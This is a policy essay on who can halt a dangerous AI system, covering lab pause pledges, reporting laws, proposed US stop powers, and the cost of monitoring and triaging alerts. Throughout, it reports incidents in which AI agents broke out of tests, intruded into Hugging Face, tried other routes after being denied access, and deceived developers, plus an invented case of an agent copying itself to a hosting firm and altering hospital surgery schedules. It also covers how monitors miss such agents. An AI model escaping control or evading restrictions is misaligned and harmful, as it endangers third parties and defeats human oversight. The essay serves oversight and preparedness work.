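Anthropic used to have the clearest rule for authorising a response in advance. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's policy defined capability levels, set out the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026),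 in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The new policy relies more on published safety goals and risk reports. Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a "Critical" model it also requires safeguards during development, and the framework's guidance is to halt further development until the company has specified which safeguards would be adequate. But according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in the same update that it might release a critical-risk model if a rival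 had already released a similar one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and an internal body reviews it before a public launch. The same process can apply to large-scale internal use. Google makes no firm promise to stop training.

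| Company | What a dangerous capability sets off | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports and published safety goals | General commitment dropped in February 2026; some commitments relate to competitors |
| OpenAI | No release at High until risks are low enough; safeguards during development at Critical | Halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | Safety case and internal review before launch | No firm promise |

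OpenAI's rule faced a real case in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It treated that doubt as enough reason to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and to keep its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met the company's new security requirements, so OpenAI set the requirements and judged its own compliance within the same few weeks. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

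Anthropic faced similar doubt in February and handled it differently. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a sabotage risk report anyway. Both responses are defensible, but a framework should state in advance whether doubt counts as crossing the threshold, so that the company doesn't make that decision when it has a finished model and a launch date.

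None of these pauses binds a company the way prompt corrective action binds a bank. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them rewrite those frameworks if they explain why. A voluntary pause can still be real, as OpenAI's were, and a company that isn't bound can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. But a company has the most reason to change its promise when keeping it is most expensive, which is also when the promise matters most.

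OpenAI has begun to adopt a stronger default, in which work stops unless someone approves it. Under a commitment to pause, work continues until somebody notices that the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November the company required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The approval still comes from inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

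Anthropic's argument about competitors suggests that a pause will work only if it binds everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards under which each company would have to prove its safeguards adequate before its models crossed an agreed capability limit. They left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its score barely changed, just as Silicon Valley Bank's capital stayed above the threshold while its bonds lost $15 billion in value.

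## Who has the legal power to stop a dangerous AI system?

A company can rewrite its own promise to pause, so a dependable halt needs a law. A *reporting duty* requires someone to tell the authorities about an incident, while a *stop power* lets an official order the activity to end. An official who receives reports but has no stop power is in much the same position as Senator Rockefeller was in 2003. As of December 2026, the laws written for advanced AI contain many reporting duties but very few stop powers.

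### The law in December 2026

| Place | Who must be told | Deadline | What the recipient may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Limits on a model's availability, withdrawal or recall |
| California | The state Office of Emergency Services, or a police or public safety agency if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nothing |
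| New York, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Nothing |
| US federal government | Nobody, under AI law | None | Nothing, under AI law |
| China | For most companies, the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours for the more serious cyber incidents | Suspension of a public service |
| Australia | The Australian Signals Directorate, by owners of critical infrastructure | 12 hours for a significant impact, otherwise 72 | Action by the owner |

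The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from the EU's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

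The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest power in any Western law to stop a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may first demand documents, run its own evaluation of the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It could skip the dialogue in an emergency, but it would still need evidence good enough to survive a challenge in the EU's courts. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

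California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if somebody dies or is injured. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it might not have been reportable, although the law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a company fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives nobody in the state government the power to order a model shut down.

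New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban and kept the reporting duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating AI models through published safety frameworks. It is much easier to agree on that approach than on who may switch a model off.

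China has shorter deadlines and broader powers. Companies must register public chatbots and similar services and pass a security assessment before release, and regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation. With the State Council's approval, officials can also restrict communications across a region. The government's nonbinding guidelines for AI emergencies sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

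Australia's reporting duty falls on whoever owns the infrastructure, so it does not oblige a foreign AI company to report what its agent has done to someone else's server. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a halt. British ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an AI incident threatened services such as energy or communications, but these would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them.

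These laws share two weaknesses. First, their deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face intrusion for a week. Even a 72-hour deadline that started with the first break-in would have expired around the time the intrusion ended. Second, the stop powers apply mainly to products, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The Commission can restrict a model's availability on the market, and China's rules for generative AI exempt research that the public cannot use.

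### The bills before Congress

The US government relies on voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that President Trump called a later agreement on safety principles "morally binding". The arrangements may be less voluntary in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

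Members of Congress have proposed several stop powers. None is law.

| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, revised in November | Secretary of Commerce | The model keeps running |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Department of Homeland Security | The model keeps running |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | National Security Agency, by reviewing models before release | The company may release the model |
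| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December | Secretary of Commerce | During an emergency, the model keeps running |

The last column matters because officials miss deadlines. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. If it did not finish in time, the developer could go ahead. Under the MONITOR Act, an overloaded regulator would delay every release, including safe ones.

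Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act stronger than the other two broad bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. States could set stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. That order is sensible, but for the first 18 months the secretary would have to decide whether to halt a system with few of the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

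The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Homeland Security could then order them to use that capacity, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. These consultations could easily use up the first hours of an emergency. The hijack protocol of 2001 failed partly because a request had to pass through so many offices.

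### How an emergency order would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most detailed emergency procedure. In its July version, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, or 24 hours to tell the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts even if nobody has been hurt, and so does unauthorised access to a model's weights. A member of the public can report an incident too. The emergency powers then work like this:

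1. The secretary of commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The order can cover development and internal use as well as public release.
2. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary can skip this if there is no time.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
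4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and which the secretary can renew only on new findings.
5. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

If a company waits ten days to ask for a hearing and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order. Courts generally may not review the provisional order until the final order is issued, so a company could be under an order for about six weeks before a judge looked at it. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

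The secretary's power to stop a model is narrower than a company's duty to report. The secretary can act only on a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This power applies before any harm occurs, which is an improvement on California's law. But a company could be required to report that it had lost control of an agent, and the secretary could be unable to order anything because the likely damage was only $200 million. A lower threshold for milder orders, such as a 48-hour pause on one test, would close much of this gap.

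The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That prevents agencies from issuing conflicting instructions, but it leaves the power with one person, who may be unavailable or unconvinced. Independent organisations that assess the largest developers would have to refer such a risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but Trahan's summary mentions no deadline for the secretary to answer.

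Trahan revised the bill in November. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Unlike the July version, it would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the change.

### Plans for an emergency

An official with the legal power to stop an AI system may not know when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no framework shared by governments and developers for analysing such an event. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers set escalation procedures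 and prepare quick, flexible ways to contain a model, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who speak up. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now sets a threshold within that company, but governments still lack a common one.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an unusually sensitive trigger for reporting incidents. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case that covers threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. Suppose the developer claims that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit a software flaw. If such a programmer does so with the model's help, the developer has an incident to report, even if no damage follows.

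The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary and investigate with extensive access to the model. It could then require every relevant developer to improve its security. Ortega took these steps from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

This trigger avoids waiting for harm, but a long safety argument contains many claims, and new evidence will weaken some of them every week. The agency would need to sort the reports quickly or they would pile up. Ortega limits the proposal to models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the July tests at OpenAI, though the same method could extend to internal models.

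China's emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in November 2025, concentrate on the first two stages. They propose that Chinese regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. This priority is reasonable, but it leaves open who would give orders once an emergency had begun.

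*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is mainly about that later stage. It separates accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases in which a model deliberately works against human control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and are easy to reset. Against a hostile model, it recommends escalation, in which officials authorise harsher measures one at a time and keep checking whether they are working.

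The measures come in three classes:

| Class | Against an accident | Against a hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and isolation | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Shutdown of networks and denial of computing power |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and factories, accepting catastrophic damage |

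Gruetzemacher also insists that responders must remove the threat before restoring anything, because otherwise hidden copies could start again as soon as power came back. OpenAI's restart in July raised the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Under the framework, which does not cover detection or verification, a response should still work when both are poor. That may be true of a circuit breaker that anyone can reset in a minute, but it is hard to accept for a Class 2 measure, because an official who cuts a country's power on weak evidence may cause a disaster where there would otherwise have been none.

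### What could a government switch off?

The table gives rough estimates for four targets, from mildest to most severe, assuming somebody has already given a lawful order.

| Target | Time to take effect | Harm if the alarm is false | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's AI service | Minutes to hours | Customers lose a tool that some hospitals, banks and software firms rely on | Copies outside the company |
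| A data centre | Hours | Every other tenant loses service too, and some data | Copies in other data centres |
| Network links | Hours to days | Payments, telephone calls and emergency services fail | Copies that keep running offline |
| Electricity | Minutes to cut, a day or more to restore | Deaths among people who need powered equipment, spoiled food, failed water pumps | Sites with generators |

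Only the first of these resembles the quick, reversible halts that suit automation. A company with a working shutdown system could take its service down almost as soon as it agreed to obey. Most of the delay would come from finding the right person to order the shutdown and the right person to carry it out. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register three contact people, which could save hours.

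Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet for five days in 2011, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct loss at about $90 million. A similar shutdown would cost far more today because much more of any economy runs online. Several people died when a fault blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and operators needed until the next morning to restore nearly all of the power, even though they had working communications and faced no adversary.

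None of these measures can recall a model whose weights anyone can download. For such models, a government would have to rely on protecting the likely targets.

### Should governments hold these powers in advance?

The main argument for giving officials a narrow emergency power in advance is that a legislature cannot write a good law during an incident that lasts three days. Officials who lack a narrow power may use a broad one instead. American law, for example, already allows the president to close communications networks when there is a threat of war. A power to suspend one test at one company would be much safer.

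Opponents worry about abuse, and they have recent grounds. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A government with the power to halt a company's main product could use the threat to obtain other concessions without issuing an order that a court could review. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by requiring written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and orders that expire. But six weeks without judicial review is too long, since a court could review a provisional order within a week while the halt stayed in place.

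Officials could also ignore a real danger. When several AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A stop power that depends on one official's belief would do little under an administration that held this view. One remedy would be for a referral from an independent assessor to pause the activity automatically for 72 hours, unless the secretary lifted the pause and gave written reasons. This would give assessors real power over their clients, so the government would need to check the assessors for bias and carelessness.

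The other serious worry is mistaken orders, whose cost depends heavily on how long they last. Suppose halting a company's whole service would cost its customers $300 million a day and avert 80% of the harm.

| Harm if nothing stops it | Probability needed to justify one day | Probability needed to justify 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 37.5% | Never justified |
| $20 billion | 1.9% | 84% |

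For a harm of $1 billion, the minimum in the FRONTIER Act, a three-day halt would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain. A one-day halt is easy to justify against a very large harm, but a six-week halt would require near-proof that the harm would occur. The first order should therefore be brief and cover as little as possible. The bill lets the secretary limit an order to particular uses or customers but does not require the first order to be limited.

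Although some people may conclude that any such power is too dangerous to grant, a narrow power over tests and internal use, with quick review by a judge, seems worth having because companies can't be relied on to stop by themselves. In June, OpenAI let its test continue after staff had traced the alert. The case for giving officials standing authority to cut networks or electricity is much weaker, because the harm from a false alarm could rival the harm they were trying to prevent.

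### A weekend in December

In an invented example, a California company is testing an unreleased model on Friday 11 December 2026. At 10 p.m. an agent escapes from the test, copies itself to a small hosting firm in Virginia, and gets into the computers of a hospital group in Germany. At 2 a.m. on Saturday a monitor pages the company's staff, who quickly halt every copy on their own machines. At 5 a.m. they discover the copy in Virginia, which they cannot switch off. Nobody has been hurt, but the agent is altering the hospitals' surgery schedule.

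The company's lawyers look for somebody to tell.

| Route | Deadline or likely time | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| California, if lives are at imminent risk | Sunday, 5 a.m. | The lawyers must decide whether a wrong schedule is an imminent risk, and which agency has jurisdiction over patients in Germany |
| California, if the agent's deception made a catastrophe more likely | 27 December | The emergency office can receive the report but cannot order a halt |
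| New York | None | The law is not yet in force |
| European Commission | Monday to Thursday | The model was never on the European market, so there is nothing to withdraw |
| German cybersecurity agency | 24 hours after the hospitals notice | Office staff may not see the altered schedule until Monday |
| FBI | Perhaps Saturday night | Agents need evidence from the company and a warrant from a judge |
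| Hosting firm | Minutes, once somebody reads the message | Nobody checks the firm's inbox for complaints at weekends |

The company should call the hospitals at 5 a.m., when it is already 2 p.m. in Germany, but no AI law in the table requires it to. OpenAI's four-week delay over the Medicare portal shows that a company may prefer to finish its investigation first.

The FBI is the only government agency that could stop the copy before Monday, and it would use its ordinary powers to search and seize computers rather than a law about AI. The hosting firm could act sooner and without an official's permission, because its contract almost certainly lets it suspend a customer who is attacking others.

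Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company would have until 5 a.m. on Tuesday to report the loss of control. The secretary could issue an order the same day if the danger to patients seemed large enough to meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting together with them, so it would probably not cover a hosting firm with no connection to the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limit here, because the company has already halted every copy it controls.

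For this incident, a legal duty on hosting firms would help more than another power over developers. The firms would have to keep someone on call at weekends and suspend an account when a developer credibly reported that its model was running on it. They would also need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes, because otherwise an employee who receives a report at 5 a.m. has good reason to wait for a lawyer before suspending the account.

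## What does readiness cost, and who should pay for it?

A hosting firm that needs to be able to suspend an account at 5 a.m. on a Saturday has to pay somebody to be available then. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works roughly 1,760 hours a year after leave, sickness and training, so the post needs about five people. At $300,000 each for pay and overheads, which is plausible for security engineers in California but high in most other places, the post costs $1.5 million a year. A small firm could instead pay somebody to be on call at home, which is much cheaper and good enough if alerts are rare.

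### Three hundred alerts a day

Suppose a company's monitors raise 300 alerts a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, for a total of 100 hours of work a day. One post staffed around the clock can review 72 alerts a day. The other 228 join a backlog that reaches almost 1,600 within a week.

| Way out | What it would take | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | 72 a day for one post | The monitor stays silent about a real danger |
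| Faster triage | Under five minutes an alert for one post | A reviewer dismisses a real danger |
| More staff | 21 to 26 people for all 300 alerts | High pay bills, and bored reviewers who judge similar alerts differently |

Twenty-one people are enough only if alerts arrive evenly and nobody is ever idle. Twenty-six people would be busy about 80% of the time and would cost $7.8 million a year. They need the spare time because alerts come in bursts. If a lone reviewer received two severe alerts at once and each took 20 minutes to review, the second review would finish after 40 minutes. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the second activity would have to stop even if it was harmless.

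The company could combine milder changes. Halving both the number of alerts and the time each one takes would cut the work to 25 hours a day, which two posts could handle comfortably.

Raising the monitor's threshold is the simplest way to get fewer alerts, but the monitor would then miss more of the slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitors are already likely to miss these. Arora would also flag any agent that is denied access and then tries another route, as the agent in the Medicare case did. That seems sensible, but agents run into restrictions constantly, so the rule could add many alerts.

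Removing what causes the alerts is safer. ExploitGym, the hacking test, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Dropping them might have prevented much of the trouble without anybody reading an alert, although the test would then be a weaker measure of what the strongest models can do. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

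### Can software do the triage?

Automated checking is cheap, but having people review what it flags can cost much more. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of how well monitors spot risky actions by office agents, each check cost about $0.0028 and typically took 430 milliseconds, so a company could check a million actions a day for $2,800. If the software flagged one action in a thousand and a person earning $75 an hour spent 20 minutes on each, the human review would cost $25,000 a day, about nine times as much.

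Companies therefore have good reason to let software filter more before a person looks. To measure what they might lose by doing so, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared a language model that audited every agent action with a cheaper system that audited only the actions flagged by a first filter.

| | Audit everything | Audit selectively |
|---|---|---|
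| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Computing used, in tokens (pieces of text) | 100% | 31% |

The cheaper system raised half as many false alarms as the full audit but missed about 50% more unsafe runs. Some of these misses came from skipping actions, but in five of the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit caught, the cheaper system had examined the relevant actions and judged them too leniently.

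The test had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, but in ordinary use nearly all runs are safe. If a company has 15,000 runs a day, a false-alarm rate of 5.9% means about 885 false alarms and 295 hours of human review each day. Auditing everything would double that. A monitor that does well on a balanced test can therefore produce more alerts than its reviewers can handle.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) suggests starting with the number of alerts that people can review. It cites an earlier experiment in which reviewers could examine only 2% of an AI's work. At 15,000 runs a day, 2% is 300 alerts. The company would set the monitor's threshold to produce 300 alerts a day and then measure how many dangers it still catches. Some monitors flag so much harmless activity that every setting produces more alerts than people can review.

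This approach reflects what a team can handle, but it can make a small budget look like a technical limit. If the monitor misses too much at 300 alerts a day, the company should consider hiring more reviewers before accepting the misses.

### What companies and governments spend

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not bill customers for this. Nearly all of the 20% is used for detection. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to every customer task in which its Astra model uses tools, at what the model's safety report calls "significant compute cost".

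OpenAI has not published how much compute it monitors, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into dollars. As a rough comparison, if a company spends $1 billion a year running the models it monitors, a 20% overhead is $200 million. The 26 reviewers would add less than 4% to that $200 million. A complete response also includes lost research time and repairs to other people's systems, which can cost far more than the reviewers.

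OpenAI's review of its agents' past actions costs more than $500,000 a day, The Indian Express reports, and the company plans to devote more computing power to it. The review covers 50 petabytes of data. According to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, AI software searches the records for cases in which models changed websites or obtained login details. This detection comes months after the events, but it has led to some response. OpenAI has contacted more than 100 organisations, though a notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in.

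Three days of that review cost as much as staffing one post around the clock for a year. One more post might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, since someone was already on call, but the company could evidently afford a much larger response team.

OpenAI says that securing its research systems also brought "great cost and delays", but it gives no figure and doesn't separate prevention from response. The delays may have wasted relatively little computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other work.

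Government institutes work with much smaller sums. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the 2026 fiscal year. OpenAI's review would use up that $10 million in 20 days. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. These bodies mainly test models and do research, so most of the money supports detection. The headline budgets do not show how much, if any, is for emergencies.

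### Good value, according to a small panel

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to rate 68 possible projects in AI security. Playbooks for responding to AI incidents came third in the published list of the most cost-effective priorities, and fourth on the raw scores. They did not make the top ten for importance. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness as

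*importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))*

"Effort" here includes difficulty and the need for coordination as well as money. Playbooks scored 11.5 for importance, far below the 46.9 for a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. But playbooks scored higher for cost-effectiveness (1.00 compared with 0.18), because the strategy's importance was divided by an effort score more than 20 times as large.

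The exact ranks deserve little weight. Fourteen people attended the workshop that rated importance, and seven others rated effort. The top rating was worth 100 points and the next one ten, so one participant switching from the second-highest rating to the highest could raise a project's average by more than six points, over half of what playbooks scored. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

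A more basic limitation is that the experts rated writing the playbooks, which is cheap, but not paying people to be awake and able to follow them. Gekker and colleagues do list clear authority to take disruptive actions as a condition of success and propose exercises to test it, and somebody has to keep paying for both.

### Why nobody wants to pay

When readiness works, there is little to see. A company that stops an agent after ten minutes has no disaster to show its board, and the finance department may reasonably ask whether the team that stopped it is necessary. Similarly, in a 2009 study of US disaster spending between 1985 and 2004, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about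 $15 in later damage.

Most of the savings from readiness also go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a response team costs $5 million a year and removes a 10% annual chance of a $200 million loss. The team is worth $20 million a year to society. But if the company would bear only 15% of the loss, while its victims and the government bore the rest, the team is worth $3 million a year to the company, which is less than it costs. Making the company liable for the whole loss would fix this in principle, but victims may never learn which agent harmed them, and a small developer could go bankrupt before it paid.

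Other industries have dealt with these two problems in several ways, with mixed success.

### Oil: a plan, a contractor and a fund

When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the pipeline operators' consortium had a plan to get equipment to such a spill within about five hours. But its barge was out of service and crews had to find and load the equipment, so the barge took about 14 hours to arrive. The ship spilled roughly 11 million gallons of oil.

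Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Under the Act, a tanker may not carry oil in American waters unless its owner has an approved plan for the worst possible spill. The owner must arrange in advance, usually by contract, for enough private crews and equipment to respond. The plan must name a person who is available at all hours and has authority to hire those crews and spend money immediately. Many shippers meet the requirement by paying for a shared response company instead of each keeping its own fleet of skimmers.

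The law also provides a standing fund, financed largely by a tax of a few cents a barrel, so that money is available before liability is settled. The Coast Guard can draw on part of it immediately, without waiting for a court ruling or a vote in Congress, and the government then bills the polluter.

Large tanker spills in American waters became much rarer after 1990, but the same law also required double hulls and raised liability, so the plans explain only part of the decline. The arrangement has two known weaknesses. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2006, after several years without another disaster of that size. Regulators can also approve plans that make no sense. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, they accepted a BP plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife.

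### Nuclear power: fees for the regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Each operating power reactor pays an annual fee of more than $5 million, and companies pay by the hour when staff review their applications. These fees support inspectors at the plants and a 24-hour operations centre. Plant owners also pay the federal emergency agency for its work on emergency plans in the surrounding communities.

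A regulator funded by fees might be reluctant to close a plant that pays them. The United States reduces this risk for nuclear power by sending the fees to the Treasury and having Congress set the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, so the commission does not directly lose money when an inspector angers a company. But when reactors close, the remaining owners must share the fixed costs, and they press for cuts. This problem would be worse for an AI regulator. If four or five companies paid nearly all the fees, each would have a lot of influence over the budget.

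### Aid that arrives before the flood

A US-funded famine warning network began warning of a food crisis in the Horn of Africa in August 2010. Donations rose steeply only after the UN declared a famine in parts of Somalia on 20 July 2011. A later study estimated that about 258,000 people died, roughly half of them children under five. Aid agencies faced other obstacles besides a lack of money. The armed group al-Shabaab had expelled several of them, and American counterterrorism law made others afraid to work in areas the group controlled. Earlier funding would still have let agencies buy food and send cash where they could operate, before families had sold their animals.

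Before Bangladesh's 2020 flood season, the UN's emergency fund agreed on what forecast would trigger a payment, how much it would release and who would receive it. On 4 July a forecast of severe flooding on the Jamuna river met the trigger, and the fund released about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent roughly $53 by mobile phone to each of about 23,000 households, mostly before the water peaked.

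In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. Households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on bad terms. The agencies did not choose the recipients at random, so some of the difference may have existed before the payments. The study also mainly compared early cash with no cash. To measure what the forecast added, researchers would have to compare early cash with the same sum sent to other households after the flood.

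Sometimes a forecast is wrong, and the fund pays out for a flood that never comes. This is easier to accept when the payment does some good anyway, as $53 does for a poor family. If an AI emergency fund spent money on a false alarm, a hospital might at least end up with better backups.

### The bonds that waited

The World Bank used investors' money for the same purpose. In 2017 it sold $320 million of high-interest pandemic bonds. If a serious outbreak met fixed conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would pass that money to poor countries. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, which also had to meet conditions on deaths, growth and spread to other countries.

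COVID-19 met the bonds' payout conditions on 31 March 2020, when it had killed more than 35,000 people. The bonds and related contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries. An outbreak that doubles every week grows more than 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so the rule delayed payment through the period when money for testing and isolation would have achieved most. The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few of them died in a second country.

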